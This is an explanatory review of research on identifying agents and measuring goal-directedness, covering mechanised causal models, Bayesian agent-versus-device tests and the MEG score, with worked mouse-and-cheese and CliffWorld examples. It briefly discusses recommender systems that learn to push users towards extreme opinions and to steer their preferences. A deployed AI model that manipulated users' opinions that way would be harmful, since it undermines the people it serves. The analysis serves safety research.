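
Kenton and colleagues build this point into their models with two layers of variables. *Object-level* variables describe what happens in an episode, and each is paired with exactly one *mechanism* variable in the second layer.

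| Object-level variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| Which way the mouse chooses to go | The rule by which it chooses |
| Which square it ends up in | How slippery the ice is |
| Whether it gets the cheese | How likely the cheese is to be on the right |

The result is a *mechanised* causal model, which differs from most causal models in allowing arrows between mechanisms. Researchers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, the law that relates air temperature to altitude stays the same whichever country's altitudes one puts into it. The mouse's rule, however, depends on the ice and the cheese.

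The two layers match a distinction that Lewis Hammond and colleagues drew in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A *pre-policy* intervention happens before the agents choose their policies, so they can adapt to it, while a *post-policy* intervention happens afterwards, when they no longer can. Changing a mechanism is pre-policy, and changing an object-level variable is post-policy.

Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse in the same world repeatedly, and the mouse learns only from earlier episodes. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the odds in every episode, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and then records what it does over many more episodes. To intervene on an object-level variable, the experimenter waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle and then changes something in a single episode, such as carrying the mouse to the left-hand square. *Characterising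 Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to cases in which each agent knows about some interventions but not others. This matters for experiments on several agents, because one may learn of a change that another misses.

### From experiments to decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 uses experiments to build a causal graph. To test whether slipperiness directly affects the mouse's rule, the experimenter varies the slipperiness, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the rule changes. With the cheese on the right 90% of the time, lowering p from 75% to 25% changes the rule from "right" to "left", so the experimenter draws an arrow from the slipperiness to the rule. Moving the cheese also changes the rule, which adds a second arrow. The experimenter repeats the procedure for every pair of variables.

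In a sense, these arrows run backwards in time. The mouse chooses before it slides or finds any cheese, yet its rule for choosing depends on how the sliding and the cheese work. Kenton and colleagues say this fits Scott Garrabrant's earlier suggestion that agents are a way for the future to influence the past through a model of the future.

An arrow into the mouse's rule doesn't yet show what the mouse wants. It responds to the ice and to the cheese, but it presumably cares about the ice only because the ice affects its chances of getting cheese. Algorithm 1 therefore labels some arrows as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of an outcome to the mechanism of a choice is terminal if it meets two conditions:

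- The choice's mechanism still responds to the outcome's mechanism when the outcome has no further effects. This shows that the system cares about the outcome for its own sake.
- The choice's mechanism stops responding when the choice itself has no further effects. This shows that the system was adapting because of what the choice brings about.

To test the arrow from the ice, suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse then gets cheese half the time, whichever direction it chooses and however slippery the ice is. It has no reason to change direction when the ice changes, so this arrow fails the condition about outcomes and isn't terminal.

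The arrow from the cheese remains, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to disconnect. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses, the mouse stops adjusting its choice to where the cheese is. The mouse must know about all these changes, so the experimenter has to make them at the level of mechanisms.

The condition about the choice's effects rules out changes that have nothing to do with goals. Suppose the fumes from a new kind of cheese make mice dizzy, so they veer left. Their rule changes with the cheese, but it would change in the same way if the direction they took had no effect on where they ended up. The arrow therefore isn't terminal, and veering left doesn't count as pursuing a goal.

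Algorithm 2 then converts the labelled graph into what Kenton and colleagues call a *game graph*. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse's world, the direction is a decision, the cheese is its utility and the position is a chance variable. If one event causes another but no mechanism responds to anything, the algorithm finds no agents. A third algorithm translates game graphs back into mechanised ones.

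In ordinary game theory, the modeller first lists the players and what each of them wants. In the causal view, the modeller infers the players and their goals from experiments, so experiments can show that the modeller was wrong about them.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their two algorithms recover exactly the right game graph under five assumptions. In plain words:

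1. Each agent's decisions and utilities hang together through the effects of those decisions, and no two agents share a utility variable.
2. Every agent acts optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows entering them.
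5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way at all.

Optimal play requires responding to very small changes in the odds. If the cheese is on the right 55% of the time, going right finds it in 52.5% of episodes. An ideal mouse goes right, and switches as soon as the chance that the cheese is on the right falls below 50%. A real mouse would need well over a thousand episodes to tell 52.5% from a coin toss, so an experimenter who tried small changes would see no adaptation and might conclude that the mouse doesn't care about cheese.

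Being able to impose any mechanism is at least as demanding. The experimenter must be able to make the mouse land on the side opposite to its choice every time, and also to make the mouse follow any rule. Somebody running a simulation can do this, and Kenton and colleagues mention software as the place where experiments are easy to run, but nobody can do it to a firm or an animal.

The fourth assumption comes close to presupposing the answer. The algorithm would mislabel anything other than a decision that adapted in the way terminal arrows detect, and the fourth assumption rules out such cases. The theorem therefore shows that these experiments will identify the players if a system is already a game between ideal players, but it doesn't show that whatever passes the test is a player.

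Kenton and colleagues consider most of their assumptions fairly benign but worry more about the first one they list, because it excludes cases that people care about. One is the assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. Because the human and the robot share a utility, the algorithm merges them into a single agent. In another case, an agent's choice affects its own utility only by changing how someone else responds, as a threat does. The algorithm then fails to detect the agent and classifies its decision as chance.

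"Discovering Agents" also gives a weaker guarantee that looks more useful in practice. The algorithm will find every decision, possibly along with some false positives, if four conditions hold. The model must include the outcome the decision is aimed at, or a variable that lies between the two. That outcome must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a system has no goals, because the experimenter may have left out the variable it pursues.

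### Two mistakes about incentives

Kenton and colleagues developed the method partly to check diagrams that safety researchers use to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. They gave two examples of how such a diagram can mislead.

The *actor-critic* method is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action 1 leads to a state worth 5 and action 2 to a state worth 3. A trained critic predicts 5 and 3, so the actor takes action 1. If the two actions then swap outcomes and the critic's predictions stay the same, the actor keeps taking action 1. But if the critic relearns, it predicts 3 and 5, and the actor switches to action 2.

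The critic adapts directly to changes in the world, while the actor adapts only to changes in the critic. The algorithms classify both as agents, with the actor aiming for high predictions and the critic aiming for accurate ones. Paul Christiano had pointed out in 2019 that a seemingly reasonable diagram could show the critic as the only agent. That diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, because neither lies between the critic's predictions and their accuracy. This is wrong for a system that learns to obtain reward, and the error comes from leaving the actor's decision out of the diagram.

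A coarser diagram leaves out the critic and shows a single agent that chooses an action to get reward. Kenton and colleagues say this diagram is also accurate, but don't give a general account of when such a simplification is legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, using the theory of *causal abstraction*, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. They argue that the whole system counts as pursuing reward, although neither part does, because the single-agent model is a valid abstraction of the two-agent one. They also use the approach to measure how far different voting mechanisms turn a group of voters into one collective agent.

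Jørgensen and co-authors face the old problem that some goal always fits, since any variable is a perfect agent for a constant utility function. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but doesn't seem to exclude the dizzy mouse, whose behaviour changes and is still optimal for a constant utility function. Kenton and colleagues do exclude the mouse, because they require that the system stop responding when its choice has no effects.

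The second mistake concerns recommender systems, which choose content for people to read or watch. A system that earns reward for clicks may push users towards extreme opinions, because extreme users are easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. They concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change users' opinions, because in their diagram the opinions users form after seeing the content do not affect the reward.

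Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, reply that the safety of this design depends on where the user model came from. Engineers usually train such models on records of past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the records would differ, which would change the model's predictions and therefore the policy that training produces. The policy therefore adapts to how content changes people's opinions, which by the adaptation test means that it is influencing them in a goal-directed way. Engineers could instead build the user model in a way that breaks this chain. The 2021 diagram looks the same in both cases, and only the arrows between mechanisms distinguish them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that safety researchers can trust these diagrams only if nothing except a decision has a mechanism that responds to other mechanisms.

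### A thermostat and the people who designed it

If a thermostat's heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too hot. The thermostat together with the process that created it would therefore adapt, so the combined system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which would change only if someone retrained them.

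Kenton and colleagues grant that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. In the discussion under the online post presenting the work, Everitt extended the idea to living things. He saw a spinal reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution, because people would have different reflexes if they had evolved differently. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

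This is a sensible account of where a thermostat's purpose comes from, but it makes the test very easy to pass. Suppose a plumber picked the rock out of a pile because it fitted the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have picked a bigger rock, so the rock together with the plumber's choice counts as an agent. The same applies to doorstops and paperweights. Someone assessing a machine mainly needs to know how much of the adapting the machine does by itself, and testing the combined system doesn't show that.

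In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, how many kinds of change in its environment it can cope with, and how many different goals someone could give it. They separate timescales using Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, a species may take thousands of generations to grow thicker fur, and a thermostat adapts only as fast as its manufacturer releases new models.

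### Which variables count as mechanisms

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom helped write *Discovering Agents*, raise the most serious technical objection. They argue that whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which of its variables someone labels as mechanisms.

In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the mouse's world, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal chance, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. One can draw the cheese's position either as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes or as a mechanism that determines which direction leads to cheese. Both drawings describe the same behavior with the same causes. But Kenton and colleagues' method detects agents only from arrows between mechanisms, so it finds an agent only when the position is drawn as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues add that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes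 a variable a mechanism.

Kenton and colleagues partly anticipated this. They say that calling something a decision or a utility makes sense only relative to a choice of variables, which they call a *frame*. Their example is a thermometer. Someone who models the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings will find that the blueprint is a decision that serves accuracy. Someone who leaves out the blueprint will find that the thermometer is the decision. Someone who leaves out accuracy will find a designer whose goal is to produce a particular kind of thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable and consistent with one another.

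This reply addresses which variables to include, but MacDermott and colleagues' complaint is about labelling variables already in the model. Kenton and colleagues' practical advice is more relevant. They say a modeller should specify how to measure and change every variable, including mechanisms, and be clear about which layer it belongs to.

Repetition gives a principled way to separate object-level variables from mechanisms. The paper illustrates this with a program that repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines, a standard problem in machine learning. In each round, the program pulls an arm and gets a payout. The arm and the payout are the object-level variables, and the mechanisms are the program's rule and the machines' odds. The odds in round 1 affect the payout in round 1, which affects the program's rule in round 2. If the arm and payout from round 1 are left out of the graph,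 an arrow runs directly from the odds to the rule, and merging the rounds gives a graph in which the rule responds to the odds. In the discussion of the post, Everitt said that the paper should have given this derivation more prominence, because it gives a natural way to divide the variables when a situation repeats.

The derivation answers much of the objection, because in an experiment the labels correspond to a physical difference between what changes within an episode and what stays the same for long enough that the system can learn about it. But the experimenter still has to decide what counts as an episode. Suppose a mouse starts to the right, sees that the cheese is on the left and turns round. The mouse has followed one fixed rule that takes account of what it sees if an episode is a whole trip, but it has changed its rule if an episode is a single step. Another commenter on Kenton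 and colleagues' post said that people can abandon a policy after a single event, so object-level events directly affect their mechanisms and the boundary between the layers is unclear even with a fixed episode length.

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, raised a broader version of the problem in the same discussion. To apply the definition to a physical system, one has to know which of its parts are a policy and which represent the effects of its actions. Carey asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle would have to be for that to count. He suspected that such questions have no objectively right answers, and thought the paper did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

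### What a system must learn in order to adapt

The adaptation test uses only a system's behaviour, but later work connects it to what the system has learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent's *regret*, the gap between its performance and the best possible. They prove that any agent whose regret stays below some limit across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model must be, and an optimal agent's model is exact. In an experiment on synthetic data, they recovered the causal model from how an agent's policy responded to changes.

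*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that can carry out many different goals on request. It uses the agent's policy to recover how the environment actually works. This is a much stronger result than finding beliefs and preferences that fit the policy, which is possible even for a policy that picks actions at random.

These theorems imply that a system that passes a demanding enough adaptation test must represent something about how its actions work. They don't show where in the system that knowledge is or what form it takes. They also imply little about systems that adapt to only a few changes. The mouse, for example, could pass the test on the ice after learning only which way it tends to slide and where the cheese usually is.

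Researchers have so far applied these methods to small models. Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples by reasoning about diagrams, and Jørgensen and co-authors discuss agents built from language models only as a potential application. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such diagrams fail to capture complexity beyond toy examples. Everitt agreed that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He sees the approach as valuable mainly because the experiment is possible in principle, which forces people to state their assumptions when they argue about what a system is trying to do.

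The method's running time is one obstacle. In the same discussion, Zachary Kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But the basic procedure in the paper also tries every combination of values for all the other variables before it rules out an arrow. With ten two-valued variables, that is 256 combinations for each pair, and with thirty it is more than 268 million. Faster methods exist for some kinds of graph, and Kenton suggested merging variables when there are too many. Merging can change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions. Kenton expected that it would not change whether the method finds any agency at all, but he had no results to confirm this.

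## The predictive view of agents as systems best predicted by a goal

Anyone can predict an ordinary thermostat well by assuming that it is trying to keep the room warm, even though it fails the adaptation test unless its makers count as part of it. Researchers who take the predictive view forecast a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal, score the forecast against what the system does, and compare the result with a forecast that assumes no goal. They can do this without changing how the system's actions affect the world, but their choice of goal-free forecast matters a great deal. Orseau and colleagues based theirs on simple reflexes, while MacDermott and colleagues used pure chance.

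### Goals against reflexes

Orseau and colleagues divide explanations of behaviour into those that treat the system as a *device* and those that treat it as an *agent*. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent has a utility function and acts to maximise it, apart from some mistakes. Since any system can be described either way, the test compares how probable each kind of description makes the recorded behaviour.

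Each group contains many hypotheses, so the observer gives every hypothesis a starting weight and takes a weighted average of the probabilities they assign to the behaviour. Call the average M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averaging penalises flexibility. For nearly any behaviour, there is a device rule that fits it perfectly, but that rule is one of a huge number, so it starts with little weight.

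The experiments use a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device's response depends only on its last move and what lies in the next cell in that direction. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 contexts and about 280 trillion fixed rules. The device average in effect learns the response to each context separately. When the triangle first meets a context, each move has probability 1/4. If it has made the same move on all n earlier visits, the probability that it does so again is (n + 1)/(n + 4). Six identical responses in one context therefore have a combined probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 if all four moves were equally likely each time.

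The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the researchers calculate the best moves from every square. They assume that the agent makes mistakes at a fixed rate and otherwise makes a best move, and they average over all error rates from 0 to 100%.

The table gives the surprise of each whole journey in nats, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
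|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight journey, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, so the odds in favour of an agent are e to the power 6.85, or about 940 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. For the wall-follower, the odds in favour of a device are about 100 billion to 1, because a short turning rule predicts its movements much better than a goal of avoiding walls does.

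These odds measure how confident the observer should be, not how strongly the system pursues a goal. The triangle that wandered for 66 steps was much less efficient than the one that went straight to its balloon, but its odds of being an agent are about 98,000 to 1 because a longer journey provides more evidence.

How well the agent description predicts a triangle that changes goals depends on the goals the observer allows. With a single fixed goal, the triangle's surprise under that description is 92.14 nats, so it looks like a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the surprise falls to 30.30 nats.

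The formula always divides the whole probability between agents and devices, even when neither predicts better than chance. For random movement, the result is 92% in favour of a device, but a forecaster who gave each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4 would have a total surprise of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is lower than under either description.

### When a device can contain an agent

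Four goals and 24 contexts suit one small grid. For a general test, Orseau and colleagues consider including every device that a computer program could describe, with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ for a program ℓ bits long. This weighting is Solomonoff's universal prior. It favours short programs, and a predictor that uses it can learn any computable pattern.

However, one of these programs is a planner. It takes a utility function and works out the best actions, so adding any utility function to it produces a device that behaves exactly like the corresponding agent. If the planner is 7 bits long, describing an agent as a device takes at most 7 extra bits, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 128 to 1, however much behaviour the observer records. A realistic planner would be much longer, which would raise the limit. But its length depends on the programming language, and in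 a language with a built-in planning command, the test could hardly favour agents at all.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a *speed prior*, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This prior penalises a device with a planner inside for the time it spends planning. But it does not penalise the agent description for planning, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on an agent's utility function. They offer this only as an example, and it is hard to see why doubling would be the right amount.

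McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let the observer choose both the system's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings. They show that every deterministic policy is then the only optimal policy for some combination of the two. For any such policy, the observer can suppose the system believes that deviating from it even once would remove all chance of success. They describe this as a challenge for the Bayesian test, because optimal behaviour has no special feature for an observer to detect. The test can still work if the observer gives such contrived beliefs very little weight, but this makes the choice of weights even more important, because the weights are then what separates agents from devices.

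McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on memory and computation will help show which attributions are useful. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs about a partially observable world and acting optimally on them. Their test doesn't compare predictions. It is stricter than requiring a match with outward behaviour, but it shows only which interpretations are permissible, not how useful each one is.

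### As random as the goal allows

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a policy than chance does. To do this, they first need to turn the goal into a prediction of behaviour. Knowing that a mouse wants cheese isn't enough to predict how often a clumsy mouse will get any, and if only perfect behaviour counted as goal-directed, a mouse that made one mistake would have no goal.

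Their solution uses the *principle of maximum entropy*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. Under this principle, you choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know, because any other would assume something you don't know. Here you know how well the system does at the goal, so the forecast is the policy that does exactly that well and is otherwise as random as possible.

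When predicting a system that acts repeatedly, one should count only the randomness in the system's choices, not the randomness in its environment. For example, someone with no goal might choose between two doors. Door A leads to the garden, and door B leads to the kitchen or the cellar with equal chance. Maximising the entropy of whole journeys makes the three destinations equally likely, so it predicts that the person will choose door B two-thirds of the time. But the extra uncertainty behind door B comes from the building, not from the person's preferences.

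*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) solved this problem by counting only the uncertainty in each action given what the system knows when it acts. This quantity is the *causal entropy*, and maximising it gives each door a probability of one half. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that maximising the other kind of entropy creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The two methods agree when the outcome of every action is certain.

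Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the forecast with maximum causal entropy has the lowest average surprise in the worst case. The worst case is the behaviour that matches the known averages but surprises the forecaster most on average. This makes the forecast a sensible choice for someone who knows how well a system performs but not how.

The researchers tested the approach by inferring a goal from imperfect flying. They deliberately added noise to the controls of a simulated hovering helicopter and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. An older method looked for a cost function that made these flights optimal, but none existed, so it produced a poor controller. The maximum-entropy method treated the errors as randomness, and its controller did at least as well as the recorded flights.

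Ziebart's method finds one set of weights on features the researcher has listed. MacDermott and colleagues instead take a utility function of any form and find, for each achievable level of success, the policy that achieves it with the highest causal entropy. These policies range from perfect pursuit of the goal, through random behaviour, to perfect avoidance.

In a Markov decision process, they are exactly the soft-optimal policies, which take better actions exponentially more often. For a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to

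exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the policy chooses at random. As β increases the policy approaches the best possible one, and negative values make it prefer worse actions.

### The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is how much better a policy is predicted by the best-fitting soft-optimal policy for a goal than by uniform chance. For a policy π and utility function U,

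MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (ln π′(action | observation) − ln(1/number of options))].

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. The average uses the actions that π really takes.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal chance, and heads towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The table compares several forecasts of the mouse's behaviour.

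| β | Predicted chance of heading for the cheese | Average log probability of what the mouse does | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 95% | −0.65 | 0.04 |
| Infinite | 100% | −∞ | −∞ |

The best forecast has β = ln 2, or 0.69, which gives the mouse a MEG of 0.19 nats. The paper labels this forecast 0.8, which is the probability of heading for the cheese; its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An infinitely rational model fails completely because it assigns zero probability to the mouse's first mistake. If the mouse always gets the cheese, the infinitely rational model is the best one, and the MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

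We can read MEG as the amount of evidence per episode for the fitted model over chance. If the 80% mouse makes 36 such choices, this evidence averages about 6.9 nats, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. MacDermott and colleagues point out that problems with more decisions give more opportunity to see this evidence, so scores tend to be higher in larger problems. Equal scores in different environments therefore don't mean the same thing.

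### Properties of the score

Utility functions have no natural units, so doubling every number in one shouldn't change the result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same under any such rescaling, or when a constant is added. Simply putting a utility function into Ziebart's formula gives a result that does depend on the scale. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG stays the same because the best β halves when the utilities double.

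The score is never negative, and it is zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. Its maximum is the sum of ln(number of options) over all decisions, and a policy reaches this if it is the only optimal one. When several actions are equally good, we can't predict from the goal which one the system will take. If two out of three paths lead to cheese, a mouse that always takes a path to cheese scores about 0.41 (ln 3 − ln 2) instead of the maximum of about 1.10 (ln 3).

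A system also scores zero for any goal about something it can't affect. A mouse might turn left whenever it rains, but it gets the same amount of rain whatever policy it follows. Assuming it wants rain therefore gives no reason to expect one policy over another, and the best forecast on that assumption is uniform over its actions.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a surprising result about systems whose decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one. If any utility function over each outcome is allowed, such a system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. The paper calls the intermediate outcome a *pseudo-terminal goal*. For example, a mouse that takes two steps towards some cheese is at least as goal-directed towards where it and the cheese end up as towards eating the cheese.

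The theorem implies that a system directed at some state of affairs next week must also be directed at some state of affairs tomorrow, so someone looking for a long-term goal can look for signs of it in the near future. But it also means that a high score doesn't identify the system's ultimate goal. A causal modeller would try to separate the earlier goal from the later one by disconnecting the cheese from the mouse's position, whereas the predictive score gives no reason to prefer the later goal.

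### How to calculate it

When a system acts several times, the value of an action depends on what the system will do afterwards. *Soft value iteration* handles this by starting with the last decision and working backwards. At the last step, the value Q of an action is just its expected utility. At each earlier step,

Q(now) = E[U(now) + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × Q(next))],

where the sum covers the actions available next. Ordinary planning would use the value of the best next action in place of the logarithm. The soft version allows for a system that sometimes chooses the others, and it approaches the ordinary version as β grows. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(βQ).

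The remaining task is to find the best β. The algorithm repeatedly changes β in proportion to

expected utility of the real policy − expected utility of the model policy.

For the 80% mouse, the real policy has an expected utility of 0.6. A model with β = 0 has an expected utility of 0, so with a step size of 1 the algorithm raises β to 0.6. That model has an expected utility of 0.54, so the next step raises β to 0.66. The steps get smaller as β approaches 0.69, where the two expected utilities match. The algorithm can't get stuck at a lesser local maximum. For a perfect mouse, β rises without limit, but the score approaches 0.69.

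Under this rule, the score depends on the real policy only through its expected utility, so two policies with the same expected utility in a given environment get the same score for that utility function. Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese when it is on the right but only 60% of the time when it is on the left. It gets the cheese 80% of the time overall, so it also scores 0.19, even though it behaves quite differently. For a known utility function, MEG therefore measures performance, rescaled to reflect how unlikely that performance would be for a system choosing at random.

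Often nobody knows which utility function to try. MacDermott and colleagues' example is a content recommender that may be trying to influence users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they choose a class of utility functions and take the highest score that any of them achieves. For a single piece of cheese, they only need to try the mouse's three possible preferences, because rescaling makes no difference. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network and β together. This search can miss the best solution, so the result is only a lower bound.

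### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. The goal gives a reward of 10, a cliff square gives −10 and every other square gives −1.

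In one experiment they took a policy and made it choose a random move some fraction of the time.

| Random moves | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. In the paper's other experiment, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the environment's reward, so making one move in ten random removes about 94% of that score. This is probably because an occasional random move next to the cliff greatly lowers the average reward, and this version of MEG depends only on that average. A more flexible utility function can still predict where the policy usually goes, so its score falls much less.

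The other experiment kept the policies optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal region along the top row and down the last column.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the environment's reward roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the end. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The unknown-utility score hardly changes. MacDermott and colleagues found that the optimal policies always went to the nearest part of the goal region. A narrower goal that rewards only those squares therefore predicts the policies better than the environment's reward does.

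That is a reasonable result for a measure of prediction, but it may mislead someone who wants to know what training has produced. The policy was optimal for both the rewarded goal and the best-fitting goal, which nobody had rewarded. This is a mild case of the old problem that many utility functions fit the same behaviour. The first row also shows that the search is weak. If the network can represent the true reward, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high as the true reward's score of 37.8, but the search found only 34.3.

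### Targets, signs and cost

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's score depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target includes the system's own actions and the utility functions are flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 when the target is going right, but 0 when the target is getting cheese that is equally likely to be on either side, because it gets the cheese half the time. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal very little. They propose choosing targets, such as the state of the world afterwards, that leave out the system's actions.

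Leaving out too many variables causes the opposite error. A mouse that is told equally often to fetch the cheese and to leave it, and always obeys, scores 0 if the target is only whether it gets the cheese. It scores 0.69 if the target also includes the instruction. This matters for any AI system that takes its goal from a user's request. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence about the chosen variables, since the system may still have a strong goal that nobody thought to measure.

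A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time has the same score, 0.19, as one that finds it 80% of the time. The formula allows negative values of β, so reliable failure counts as much as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that either result is unlikely to be an accident. They also offer the simple option of making the score negative when a policy does worse than random behaviour. This seems worth doing in safety work, where it usually matters whether a system protects something or destroys it.

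A system can also have a MEG of 0 even when it pursues a goal as well as its memory allows. Suppose a driver wants the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. The best he can do is turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. This policy is uniformly random, so his MEG is 0.

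The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but warn that the computation may be intractable for systems with many variables. The score covers only behaviour on distribution.

Both measures apply to a system that someone has already picked out. It is obvious which object might be the agent in the mouse's world, but it may not be obvious in a video or a large simulation. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) addresses this earlier step with a learning system that must infer another agent's policy from a stream of observations of their shared environment, without a labelled list of that agent's actions.

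### What the goal has to beat

The strength of the evidence for a goal depends on whether the rival explanation is a reflex or pure chance. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese in all of 100 trials, 50 with the cheese on each side. If the mouse chose sides by chance, the probability of this record would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. MEG compares the goal with chance, which gives 69 nats of evidence for the goal, or odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

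Orseau and colleagues' formulas give a very different answer. A device needs two rules, "left when the cheese is on the left" and "right when it is on the right". Learning each rule from 50 trials gives those trials a probability of 1/51, so the whole record has a probability of 1/2,601. If the system is instead an agent that either wants or avoids cheese, with an unknown error rate, the record has a probability of 1/101. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore only 26 to 1.

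Even those odds depend on how the observer describes the behaviour. If the possible actions are "towards the smell" and "away from the smell", the device needs only one habit, so its probability rises to 1/101 and the odds fall to 1 to 1. The mouse hasn't changed, and the goal had an advantage only because the reflexes were described in terms of left and right.

Orseau and colleagues similarly place the thermostat on the border between device and agent, because "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature close to the target" are about equally simple. MEG has no such border. If following the thermometer reading is the only policy that keeps the room comfortable, the thermostat gets the maximum score, as would a person with the same two options and the same record.

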